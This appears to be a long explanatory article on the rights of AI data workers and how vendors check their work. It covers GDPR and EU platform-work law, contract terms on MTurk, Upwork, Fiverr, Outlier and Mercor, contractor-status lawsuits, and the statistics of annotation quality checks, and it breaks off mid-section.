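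Outlier may not be unusual in sharing workers' identifying details, though that would not make the practice lawful. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that all nine sent details such as names and email addresses to outside companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

If the allegations are accurate, the trackers also conflict with the secrecy that vendors demand from workers. A page address could reveal which project a worker was on. Facebook's owner, Meta, competes with some of Scale's other clients, who would presumably not want Meta to have that information.

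### Scale's reply

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on October 28. It said it discloses its practices and requires consent for them, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. On some projects a separate tool records time and screen activity, and Scale said workers opt into it and switch it on themselves.

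Scale discloses a good deal about that tool. According to an August 2026 notice quoted by Popular AI, it captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. That is around 480 images in an eight-hour day, and they can include other tabs, private notifications and information about other people. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days and video after 90, with some exceptions. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image.

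But the notice says that Scale's legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR is "legitimate interests", not consent. This basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if its needs outweigh the person's rights. Scale may have used "consent" in its everyday sense when it spoke to Reuters. The difference matters because legal consent has to be free, and a worker who refuses monitoring can't start or continue paid sessions on the projects that require it. They can still look for other projects on Outlier, though there may not be any.

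Legitimate interests seem a more honest legal basis for the screen tool, but they would not be enough for facial measurements used to identify someone, because the GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data. A company in Scale's position would normally need explicit consent. Regulators will therefore have to decide whether a person freely agrees to a face scan when refusing means losing access to paid work.

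No regulator had made a finding by early November 2026. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so there is no lead regulator and the four authorities could reach different conclusions. They may also take years to decide. In late October, noyb listed 408 of its 890 cases as pending.

The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Scale, 4% of 2025 revenue is just under $40 million. Spain offers some precedent for action over work software. Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Spanish regulator fined a company that made drivers install apps on their own phones, because the apps collected more data than the job required.

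### What the GDPR requires companies to tell workers

The GDPR applies to a US company that monitors people's behaviour in the EU, and it protects contractors as well as employees. A company that collects personal data has to tell people who it is, what it will use the data for, its legal basis, how long it will keep the data, and who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient. It also has to tell them before it uses the data for a new purpose.

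People can also ask for a copy of their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's highest court held that someone who makes such a request is generally entitled to the names of those who received the data. A European who sold a voice recording could therefore ask the vendor which companies received it. The vendor might reply that the client's name is a trade secret. The GDPR gives some weight to trade secrets, but they don't justify refusing all information.

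This right may not help someone who ranks chatbot answers. The same court decided in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data, so ratings that a vendor stores under a worker's name might be the worker's personal data too. But if the vendor removes everything that identifies the worker before delivery, the client may receive no personal data. The GDPR would then largely not cover how the client uses the ratings, whether to train a chatbot or a weapon.

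### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive deals mainly with how platforms manage people. It presumes that workers are employees when the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions. The directive also gives these rights to self-employed people and covers online work, so it seems to apply to platforms like Outlier.

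By the first working day, a platform has to explain which systems monitor workers or make decisions about them, what those systems record, and the main factors used in those decisions. It must give written reasons when it suspends an account or refuses payment, and answer a request for review within two weeks. The Outlier worker in the US survey regained access after three months.

| What a worker may ask | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
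|---|---|---|
| Does this train AI? | Yes, if the vendor uses personal data for it | No specific right |
| Who is the client? | Often, if the client receives personal data | No specific right |
| What will the system do? | Only as far as the stated purpose covers it | No specific right |
| Who else may use the data? | Yes, for personal data | No specific right |
| How does the platform judge me? | Some information about fully automated decisions | Detailed information about automated systems |

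The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect personal data when the person is not working or offering to work. Platforms also may not identify someone by comparing their face with a database of other people's faces, but checking a selfie against the same person's identity card seems to remain legal.

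These bans may be more useful than the information rights. *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that laws on workplace data should restrict harmful practices instead of merely revealing them. A worker who needs the money can know exactly how they are monitored and still have no real choice about it. But information helps unions and researchers, and regulators would struggle to know what to ban without it.

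Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. Only four of the 27 did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

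France was still drafting its law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported in November that the chamber representing Germany's states had recently called on the government to present a bill. The delay is a little odd, since no government voted against the directive and only Germany abstained, according to *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026).

Countries that missed the deadline risk fines, but workers there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until those countries put it into national law. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints, only Italy met the deadline. The complaints don't depend on the directive, because the GDPR already applies directly in every member state.

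Most of these rights don't apply to someone in Kenya or the Philippines who works for a US vendor. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency, describes a workforce of millions concentrated in the Global South, where regulatory safeguards are weak. Vendors could give all of their workers the notices that EU law requires, since they have to write them for their European workers anyway.

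## How contracts and platform terms divide rights in the data

A piece of training data usually involves at least two contracts, one between the worker and the vendor and another between the vendor and the client. The worker's contract affects what the client can do with the work, even if the worker never learns the client's name. On a freelancing marketplace, the worker and the client also have a contract with each other, often on the marketplace's standard terms.

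Rights pass along this chain one contract at a time, and nobody can pass on a right they don't have. Suppose a speaker lets a vendor use a recording only to train speech recognisers, and the vendor sells it to a client "for any purpose". The client can sue the vendor for breaking its promise, but it still has no permission to build a voice generator. Under US copyright law, honestly trusting the vendor may reduce the damages the client owes, but it isn't a defence.

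Some vendors limit how buyers can use their data. Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* lets buyers sell models trained on its data, but not the data itself or models that reproduce a contributor's recognisable voice. To be sure that contributors had agreed to the permitted uses, a buyer would also need to see their contracts.

Published terms may be a poor guide to what the largest clients receive. Any separately signed agreement overrides Scale AI's standard customer contract, last updated in February 2024, and a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars presumably has such an agreement.

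### How ownership passes

An assignment transfers ownership of a work, while a licence lets somebody use the work without owning it, perhaps only for certain purposes. A worker who grants a non-exclusive licence to a recording can sell it again, which isn't possible after assigning all rights in it.

US copyright law also treats the employer or client as the author of a "work made for hire" from the start. An independent contractor's work qualifies only if both sides sign a written agreement and the work belongs to one of nine types. These include translations and compilations, but not sound recordings. They also include "answer material for a test," which might cover some rubrics, although Congress presumably meant tests taken by people.

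Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* shows how a platform can deal with this uncertainty. It classed everything a worker produced as work made for hire for the client. If the law did not then give the client ownership, the worker assigned or exclusively licensed all rights to the client for no extra pay. Workers also waived their moral rights, which let authors insist on being named and object to damaging changes. These rights are weak in the US but strong in France, where authors generally can't give them up, so the waiver may have had less effect on French workers.

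On MTurk, ownership passed to the client as soon as the worker did the task. The client could reject the result for good cause and pay nothing, and no clause gave the rights back to the worker. A client could therefore own work it had refused to pay for and train a model on it.

Upwork's default terms have been fairer on this point. In a forum thread with Ryan H (2017), a user in 2021 cited a clause that gave the client ownership once the freelancer was paid in full. A reply to Rob J (2019) on the same forum confirmed that the default terms applied unless the parties agreed otherwise. These posts are old, so freelancers should check the current terms.

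When work goes through a data vendor, the vendor may own it first. DeleteMe, a company that helps people remove personal data from the web, reports that Outlier's terms automatically assign everything workers create to Outlier, or grant it a perpetual, irrevocable licence where assignment isn't possible. Mercor has its workers sign an agreement on confidential information and the assignment of inventions, as well as its terms of work.

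These clauses may transfer less than they seem to, because copyright doesn't cover some of the data. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright requires at least a little creativity and that hard work alone isn't enough. An expert's sample answer would normally qualify, but a choice of 2 on a seven-point scale almost certainly wouldn't. The vendor controls such ratings mainly because it has the files and its contracts require secrecy. A worker who wanted to stop a client from using the ratings would get little help from copyright, even if the worker hadn't assigned any rights.

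Text that a worker secretly takes from a chatbot has a similar problem, since US copyright requires a human author. According to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025), Upwork's September 2025 rules forbid freelancers to present AI-generated content as their own, particularly if the client has banned AI or the content infringes someone else's rights. If a freelancer breaks this rule, the client may pay for exclusive ownership and not get it, because nobody owns the text.

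### Five services compared

Platforms often revise their terms. In July 2026, for example, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, detected that Upwork's user agreement had changed from version 8.1 to 8.2. The table therefore gives dates where they are known. A dash marks a term too uncertain to compare.

| Term | MTurk | Upwork | Fiverr | Outlier | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the work | Client, once the worker does the task | Client, once it has paid in full | Buyer in most cases, with separate terms for voice-overs | Outlier | Worker signs an inventions assignment |
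| AI training by the platform | Allowed, with no opt-out in the agreement | Allowed unless the user opts out | Broad licence to posted content, with no AI setting | Ownership appears to allow it | — |
| Name, voice or face | No special term | — | Basic voice-over price excluded commercials | Face checks to verify identity | Lawsuit alleges AI training on recorded interviews |
| Confidentiality | Covers information about Amazon and the site | Client and freelancer keep project information secret | — | Workers may not share or keep project material | Worker signs a confidentiality agreement |
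| Worker's promises | Accurate human work; covers Amazon's losses | No passing off AI work; covers some of Upwork's losses | Has the rights to anything submitted | Own unaided work; covers Outlier's legal costs | No work for Mercor's clients for two years afterwards |
| Disputes with the platform | Individual arbitration or small claims court | Individual arbitration | — | Individual arbitration for US workers | Mercor says arbitration is required |
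| Date | Undated; site closed in September 2026 | Ownership 2021, AI rules 2025, licence May 2026 | Ownership as in the 2025 Lovo ruling; the rest undated | Undated | Two-year rule 2024; the rest undated |

Mercor's two-year rule comes from an older version of its *Terms of service* and covers any company that Mercor introduces a worker to, directly or indirectly. Someone like Katya would have had trouble following the rule because she didn't know the company's name. California, where Mercor is based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working in their trade.

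### Who covers a loss

A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the worker wrote an answer and has the right to sell it. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. If a client or platform faces a claim over a piece of data, the two together let it demand that the worker who supplied the data cover its losses.

Fiverr makes users responsible for having the necessary rights before they submit anything, according to ConductAtlas. Amazon went further by requiring MTurk users to cover its costs from any claim about tasks they performed or requested, or from any dispute with another user. Amazon accepted no responsibility for the legality of tasks and took no part in disputes between workers and clients.

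The agreement also limited what a user could recover from Amazon to the fees Amazon had earned on that user's tasks in the previous twelve months. It set no limit on what a worker might owe Amazon.

Few companies would pursue an annotator for a large sum because few annotators could pay it. An annotator's indemnity therefore gives a vendor's clients much less protection than its wording suggests. It can still deter the worker from complaining, and the vendor can use it to reassure clients. Checking where the data comes from is more useful to clients than collecting indemnities from thousands of workers.

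### Secrecy and arbitration

Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which cover all of Scale AI's worker platforms, forbid workers from identifying customers or sharing task instructions, even with other contributors outside approved channels. Workers also may not print project material, save it on their own devices or keep records of it outside the platform. A worker who follows these rules will have no copy of the work in a later dispute over who made it or how good it was.

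The guidelines also ban workers from monitoring traffic on the platform's systems. Read strictly, the rule would forbid the network captures behind the GDPR complaints about Outlier. Regulators can still investigate, but they would have less evidence if every worker followed the rule.

On Upwork, by contrast, the default terms require both the client and the freelancer to keep what they learn about each other confidential, according to *Non-disclosure agreements*, Upwork's help text for clients. They can add a stricter agreement, but Upwork won't enforce it for them.

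MTurk's agreement required disputes with Amazon to go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court, except for small claims and some intellectual property cases. Workers had to bring their cases individually. Amazon promised to refund the filing and arbitration fees for claims under $10,000 unless the arbitrator found the claim frivolous.

The ban on joint cases probably matters more. A vendor that underpays 10,000 workers by $200 each keeps $2 million, but hardly any of them will spend weeks on a claim for $200. A class action lets one case cover them all. Upwork's terms also rule out class actions, according to ConductAtlas, and HumanSignal, another platform for AI training work, requires individual arbitration. Section 22 of OpenTrain AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) lets users opt out of arbitration where the law permits, which is a considerable improvement for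 users who read that section.

### Rights in a voice or face

Owning a recording doesn't give a client every right to the voice in it, because laws such as the New York law at issue in the Lovo case protect voices separately. MTurk's agreement assigned all rights in the work product but had no clause on voices or faces. A client that bought recordings there and wanted to clone a speaker's voice would have been wise to ask the speaker for separate permission.

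Vendors also collect voices and faces before paid work begins. Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like* describes a lawsuit filed on April 21, 2026 that accuses Mercor of training AI models on recorded job interviews and sharing data from contractors' computers with clients. If this is true, some applicants supplied training data without being hired. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) counts at least seven other class actions that followed Mercor's security breach, which allegedly exposed recorded interviews and facial data. No court had ruled on the allegations in these reports.

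An applicant would reasonably expect the recruiter to watch an interview, but has much less reason to expect it to be used to train a model. A separate question on the application form would show whether the applicant agrees to that use.

### When the platform trains on the work

A client that hires a freelancer through a marketplace can usually train models on the work because the client owns it. The marketplace may claim a separate right to train its own models on the same work, under terms the client and freelancer both accepted when they joined.

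Upwork made its rights in users' data explicit in new terms on January 5, 2026. Terms.Law's *Upwork's New AI & Data Rules* (2025), a lawyer's guide for companies, says the terms cover contracts, finished work, code, designs and messages with freelancers. ConductAtlas quotes a clause giving Upwork an "irrevocable, perpetual" worldwide licence to use the content unless the user opts out. It adds that the licence still covers earlier content after a user closes their account.

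Upwork users are opted in by default but can opt out in their account settings. In *Upwork's 2026 AI Policy*, Tokmakov writes that the default covers work, communications and other platform data, and that Upwork has confirmed some AI features may work less well for people who opt out. He believes the vast majority of users remain opted in because they don't know they have a choice. His evidence, community discussions, is thin, but people do tend to leave default settings alone. Opting out protects only later content, so someone who opts out after a year can't take back that year's work.

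Once the client has paid for a piece of work and owns it, the freelancer's permission alone shouldn't be enough to allow AI training on it. Terms.Law (2025) describes Upwork as requiring a "double opt-in", which seems to mean that both sides have to allow training. Training is allowed by default, so a client and freelancer who have never changed their settings have both allowed it. If either opts out, the work should be safe from training from then on.

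Upwork gives large companies more protection than other users. Its help page *Control your AI preferences* says that Upwork excludes Enterprise clients from AI model training and that their contracts override parts of its privacy policy. Small businesses and freelancers have to find the opt-out setting to get similar protection.

The indemnity is harder to justify. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from Upwork's terms of May 5, 2026, that requires users to cover claims arising from Upwork's own use of their content under the licence. If a freelancer uploads a report containing another company's secrets, Upwork trains on it, and that company sues Upwork, the freelancer or client could have to pay for a use they never actively chose. It would be fairer for Upwork to carry this risk, since it decides what to train on and can filter the data first.

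Terms.Law found that Upwork doesn't allow third parties to train their models on customer data. The licence therefore seems to be for Upwork's own products, such as its assistant Uma, rather than for selling freelancers' work to AI developers.

Fiverr's position is less clear. Terms.Law found no panel for AI preferences and no explicit promise against use by third parties. It also reports that outside developers can build tools using Fiverr's dataset. ConductAtlas' *Perpetual Intellectual Property License to Fiverr* says that anyone who posts a portfolio or service description gives Fiverr a permanent free licence to it. ConductAtlas' interpretation is that this licence could cover AI training.

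Fiverr has also offered freelancers a way to train AI on their own work, for $25 a month. TechCrunch's *Fiverr wants gig workers to offload some of their work to AI* (2025) reports that the company assured freelancers it wouldn't use their data to train its in-house models. Digital Watch's *New Fiverr AI model offers creative control to freelancers* reports that freelancers would own what their models generated and set the price for its use. This is a good offer for freelancers with plenty of unsold work, but those who train a model on old commissions may be using images that now belong to the buyers.

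MTurk's agreement let Amazon keep the tasks clients uploaded and the work they received, and use both to improve its machine learning products. A developer that gathered preference data entirely through the site would have let Amazon, a possible competitor, learn from it. Clients could have reduced this risk by collecting the answers on their own web pages.

### The files from a previous job

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from their past or current jobs. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026), which relays the report, says OpenAI wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets, slides or code, not summaries, along with the request from a manager or colleague that had led to each one. OpenAI planned to compare its models' output with the professionals' work. Contractors could also invent examples if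 they were realistic.

Most of the value was in work that would be hard to invent. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* quotes instructions to upload long or complex pieces of work that had taken hours or days. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal information, confidential data and material such as unreleased product details, and directed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice on doing so.

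Removing confidential details from a file doesn't change who owns it. In the US, the employer normally owns the copyright in anything an employee writes as part of the job. A marketing manager who deletes every name and number from a launch plan still has a copy of the employer's launch plan. They can sign a contract that assigns the plan to Handshake, but the contract transfers no rights in it, and any warranty that they own it is false. If the file then reached OpenAI, the company would have no valid permission to use it.

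Some contractors will have had permission to share their files. A self-employed consultant may have kept the rights to a report, and a small firm may have let an employee share an old spreadsheet. But OpenAI can't tell from a file alone whether the contractor had permission to share it.

The contractor faces the most immediate risk. Sharing even a cleaned file can break a confidentiality agreement with an employer, and a contractor who uploads work from a current job could be fired. Contractors may also misjudge what is secret. Project names can remain in a spreadsheet's hidden cells or in code comments, and a pricing formula may be valuable even if it names no one.

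OpenAI takes a risk too. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that the company was trusting contractors to decide what was confidential and "putting itself at great risk". US law can make a company liable for using a trade secret if it had reason to know that someone had revealed it improperly. The instructions to remove secrets would help OpenAI's defence, but because the company asked for real work files, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

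According to Outlook Business, Wired found it unclear what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake relied on. Even a strict indemnity from the contractors would be of limited use, because someone paid $100 an hour can't cover a trade secret judgment worth millions. Most of a large loss would fall on OpenAI or Handshake. The employer is worst off, because it may lose control of its material without ever learning that anyone uploaded it.

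How OpenAI used the files also matters. The document that Wired quoted describes measuring model performance, while Outlook Business reports that the files would also help train models. Both uses involve copying, but a company might object more strongly to training because a model could reproduce parts of its work for competitors.

OpenAI considered obtaining data from companies that had closed down, but dropped the idea because it worried that it couldn't fully remove personal information. Ownership would have been much simpler, at least for files the closed company had written itself and still had the right to sell.

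Invented material avoids most of these problems. Mercor's teams that role-play a fictional mining company create documents that never belonged to another employer. Mercor's *Intellectual Property Lawyer* job listing is a less clear case. It offers $100 to $120 an hour to build a "realistic" digital workspace centred on the folders a lawyer uses every day, including client memos, draft patents and email threads. "Realistic" suggests that the documents should be fictional. But a lawyer who borrowed too much from real cases could still breach duties to clients, which are usually stricter than those in an ordinary non-disclosure agreement.

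### Would employee status change who owns the data?

If a data worker is an employee, US copyright law normally gives the employer ownership of the work, even without a contract clause saying so. A contractor keeps the copyright unless a signed contract transfers it or the work counts as made for hire. Vendors that classify their workers as contractors therefore need thorough assignment clauses.

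A data worker could win the minimum wage as an employee and still count as a contractor under copyright law. California's ABC test for wages treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. The US Supreme Court's test for copyright weighs many facts about the relationship, such as who provides the tools and who pays for benefits.

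Because the contracts already transfer the rights, a worker who won employee status would usually get better pay but wouldn't keep more of the data. They could also gain some freedom to discuss pay with colleagues, which US labour law protects for most private-sector employees but not for independent contractors.

California also links ownership to employment status. Someone who commissions a work under a signed agreement that it is made for hire can become the worker's employer for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work. In the MTurk agreement, Amazon declared tasks to be work made for hire and also stated that workers couldn't claim this compensation. Amazon might have had difficulty defending both clauses in California, at least for the types of work that copyright law lists as eligible.

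### The lawsuits over contractor status

The case against Scale AI has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued the company in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, summarises the case in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*.

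The settlement covers people who lived in California while they worked as contributors for Scale or two associated companies between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. A San Francisco judge has preliminarily approved it, which normally allows the lawyers to notify class members before a final hearing. The settlement doesn't establish that Scale's workers were employees, so other vendors can still argue that theirs are not.

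DeleteMe reports that Outlier's terms rule out class actions, yet Scale settled one. Some class members may never have accepted those terms, or Scale may have preferred one payment to years of separate arbitrations. Either way, a waiver doesn't necessarily make a group claim by workers hopeless.

The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI on May 9, 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. The same day, a former worker in New York sued Scale and its contracting firm HireArt, alleging wage theft.

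The lawyers who brought the first Scale case sued Surge AI later that month. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the complaint alleges Surge deliberately misclassified annotators who worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Taskers and Trainers* by Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the workers, the workers in both cases are seeking business expenses and unpaid wages, including pay for training time. There appeared to be no ruling on contractor status in the Surge case by early December 2026.

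Mercor faces a similar claim in Texas. A lawsuit filed on May 8, 2026 accuses the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor tells its workers that all contracts on its platform are independent contractor arrangements, but that label doesn't settle their legal status if the company controls the work as closely as the lawsuits allege.

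In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). There was no sign of a decision by early December. If the judge agrees, the worker who sued may have to arbitrate alone, and a public court may never decide whether the other 30,000 workers were employees.

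## How platforms check quality and where the checks fail

Vendors and clients could check a dataset's quality by redoing every item, but that would cost about as much as the original work, so they rely on cheaper checks.

| Check | How it works | What it can detect | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Applicants do sample tasks before they join | Lack of skill | People who pass and then stop trying |
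| Gold questions | The vendor mixes in tasks with known answers | Guessing and misread instructions | Workers who recognise the gold questions |
| Repeated labels | Several people do the same item, or one person does it twice | Random mistakes | Mistakes that several workers share |
| Reviewers | A second worker reads the finished work | Faults in long answers | Faults that the reviewer also misses |
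| Timing data | Software records speed, typing and pasting | Rushing and pasted text | A chatbot's answer that the worker retypes slowly |
| Identity checks | The vendor checks documents, faces or locations | False names and duplicate accounts | A verified person who lets someone else do the work |

Timing data can also count against careful workers. A contractor named Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard, told Fortune (2023) that software flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said the vendor Appen handled all performance reviews. If a vendor penalises both fast and slow work, people will learn to finish close to the expected time, and the timing data will be much less useful for identifying careful workers.

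### Gold questions

Gold questions work best when workers can't tell them from real tasks. This is fairly easy to arrange for photo labelling but harder for preference data, because two careful people may reasonably prefer different answers.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find pairs of answers in which one was clearly better. On most of the six datasets, the model's most confident predictions matched people's choices more than 90% of the time. They then recruited 90 workers on Prolific and compared these realistic gold questions with obvious ones that told the worker which option to pick. Workers who got all the gold questions right were more accurate on the other questions than workers who missed some, and the gap was larger with the realistic gold questions. The sample was small, but the result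 makes sense, since even a careless worker can follow an instruction to pick the first option.

A few gold questions won't reliably catch a worker who is only sometimes careless. Suppose a worker judges 80% of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Random picks are right half the time, so this worker gets about 90% of the gold questions right and has a 35% chance of answering ten in a row correctly. With 100 gold questions, the worker would miss about ten. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred, partly because a system with only a few is easier to cheat.

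Easy gold questions show whether a worker is paying attention, but they don't test judgement on close calls, which may make up most of the dataset. A worker who pastes every question into a chatbot would probably pass, since an AI model chose these questions from those it could easily answer.

### Majority voting

Vendors can give the same item to several workers and keep the most common answer. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for one worker.

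If two of the three workers paste in the same chatbot's answer, that answer always wins the vote. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right only 70% of the time, and the vendor would have done better to ask one careful person.

Copying would raise the agreement rate, so the rate would not reveal the problem. Two independent workers would agree on 68% of questions, but in a group of three with two copiers, the average across all pairs would be about 75%. Each copier would agree with the other two workers 81% of the time on average, and the honest worker only 62% of the time. A vendor that removed whoever disagreed most would therefore remove the honest worker.

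### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority voting gives every worker the same weight. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates how often each worker makes each kind of mistake and gives more weight to reliable workers. It can allow for a worker who spots nearly all abusive posts but also marks a fifth of harmless ones as abusive.

Because nobody knows the true answers at the start, the method begins with a guess, such as the majority's answer to each question. It compares each worker's labels with these guesses to estimate their error rates. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. For one item, the calculation is:

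P(k) ∝ π(k) × C₁(k, ℓ₁) × C₂(k, ℓ₂) × …

Here π(k) is the share of items whose true answer is k, and C₁(k, ℓ₁) is how often worker 1 gives the label ℓ₁ when the true answer is k.

Suppose one worker is right 95% of the time and answers "no", while two workers who are each right 60% of the time answer "yes". If both answers are equally common overall, "no" scores 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and "yes" scores 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The method therefore gives "no" a probability of about 89%, although the majority voted "yes".

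Multiplying these numbers is valid only if workers make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the method to combine labels from two AI models, states this assumption. Workers who copy each other violate this assumption, which can make the estimated error rates badly wrong. In the earlier example with two copiers, the error rates that best fit the answers are zero for each copier and 38% for the honest worker, but the true rates are 30% for each copier and 20% for the honest worker.

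Gold questions would help the vendor find the true error rates, but the method would still count the copied answer twice. The copiers would outvote a more accurate worker, because two "yes" votes from workers who are right 70% of the time multiply the odds of "yes" by about 5.4, while one "no" from a worker who is right 80% of the time divides them by only 4.

Difficult items cause a similar problem because many people may misread the same blurry photograph. A related method, GLAD, estimates how hard each item is, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, but it gives each worker a single ability score. It can't represent someone who is good at spotting abusive posts but bad at recognising harmless ones.

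### How much a reviewer has to check

Reviewers can find faults that a simple vote would miss, such as an invented figure in a long answer. Checking preference ratings is much harder. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many ratings an expert would need to inspect to tell a fully careful worker from one who sometimes picks at random. On three of four datasets, the expert would need roughly 100 to 500 ratings per worker, even under optimistic assumptions. If a worker rates 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to redo about 10% to 50% of a week's work. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

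Reviewers struggle to tell careful workers from careless ones mainly because of close calls. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A careful worker and a careful reviewer will agree only 52% of the time, while a worker who tosses a coin will agree with the reviewer 50% of the time. The reviewer would need to check very many such pairs to tell the two workers apart.

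The researchers propose showing workers some pairs of answers twice. If a fully careful worker repeats 95% of their choices, someone who is careful on only 80% of pairs will repeat about 86%. This difference is much clearer, and the vendor doesn't have to pay an expert. But the calculation assumes that careless workers choose at random. A worker who always picks the longer answer, or always asks the same chatbot, could look extremely consistent.

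Some projects have an AI model suggest a label and a person approve it, but a person who has already seen the model's answer is a poor independent check on it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this arrangement on subjective tasks with 410 annotators. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but the annotators felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. AI models then scored much higher when tested against these labels than against labels from people working unaided. On some labels, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56.

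### When careful work pays

Checks also affect how hard workers try. Suppose a task pays w, and doing it carefully takes extra effort that costs the worker c. The vendor catches careless work with probability q. A worker who is caught loses w and also V, the extra future earnings they would have made by staying rather than working elsewhere.

A careful worker ends up with w + V − c. A careless worker ends up with (1 − q)(w + V) on average. Careful work therefore pays if:

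q(w + V) ≥ c

Suppose a task pays $3, the worker values the extra effort of doing it carefully at $3, and the vendor catches 10% of careless work. To remove the incentive to be careless, getting caught must lose the worker at least $30. That is the $3 payment (w) plus at least $27 in other losses (V), equal to the pay for nine more tasks. If the worker lost only the payment, carelessness would save $3 of effort and lose 30 cents on average.

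Vendors also reject good work by mistake. If this happens with probability f, a careful worker ends up with (1 − f)(w + V) − c on average, and the condition becomes:

(q − f)(w + V) ≥ c

If the rate of wrongful rejection (f) is 4%, the future earnings at stake (V) must rise from $27 to $47 to keep workers careful, because careful workers can also lose those earnings. A stricter check may not help. If it raises the chance of catching careless work (q) from 10% to 15% but also raises f from 4% to 9%, workers have no more reason to be careful than before.

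Platforms sometimes reject workers wrongly. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes internal documents listing workers suspected of cheating and others the company had banned by mistake. In their review of research on these platforms, Rahman and Sultana found that workers often had no effective way to challenge a suspension.

The model also suggests that unstable projects weaken a vendor's own checks. If workers expect a project to end tomorrow, V is close to zero and the threat of removal has little effect. A spare account also weakens the threat, because its owner can keep working after losing the first one. Vendors could probably get more careful work by promising steadier hours and handling appeals better, even if they caught no more cheats.

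A vendor might also pay a bonus only to workers who pass a quality test, but workers then have a reason to do just enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculated how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can see exactly how much effort workers make. When the number of checks is already large, quadrupling it cuts the shortfall to a little under half with the pass-or-fail bonus and to about a quarter with steadily rising pay. The result is theoretical, and a complicated pay formula might confuse workers or seem unfair.

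Money isn't the only motive. Many people take pride in careful work whether or not anyone checks it. But one contractor told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor wanted to sabotage the models, so the threat of losing a few dollars might not have stopped them.

### The first estimates of AI-written answers

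The often repeated figure that up to 46% of MTurk workers used AI comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid workers $1 each to summarise a medical abstract and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. They then trained a classifier on older human-written summaries and new ChatGPT ones, and used it to estimate which of the 46 came from a chatbot.

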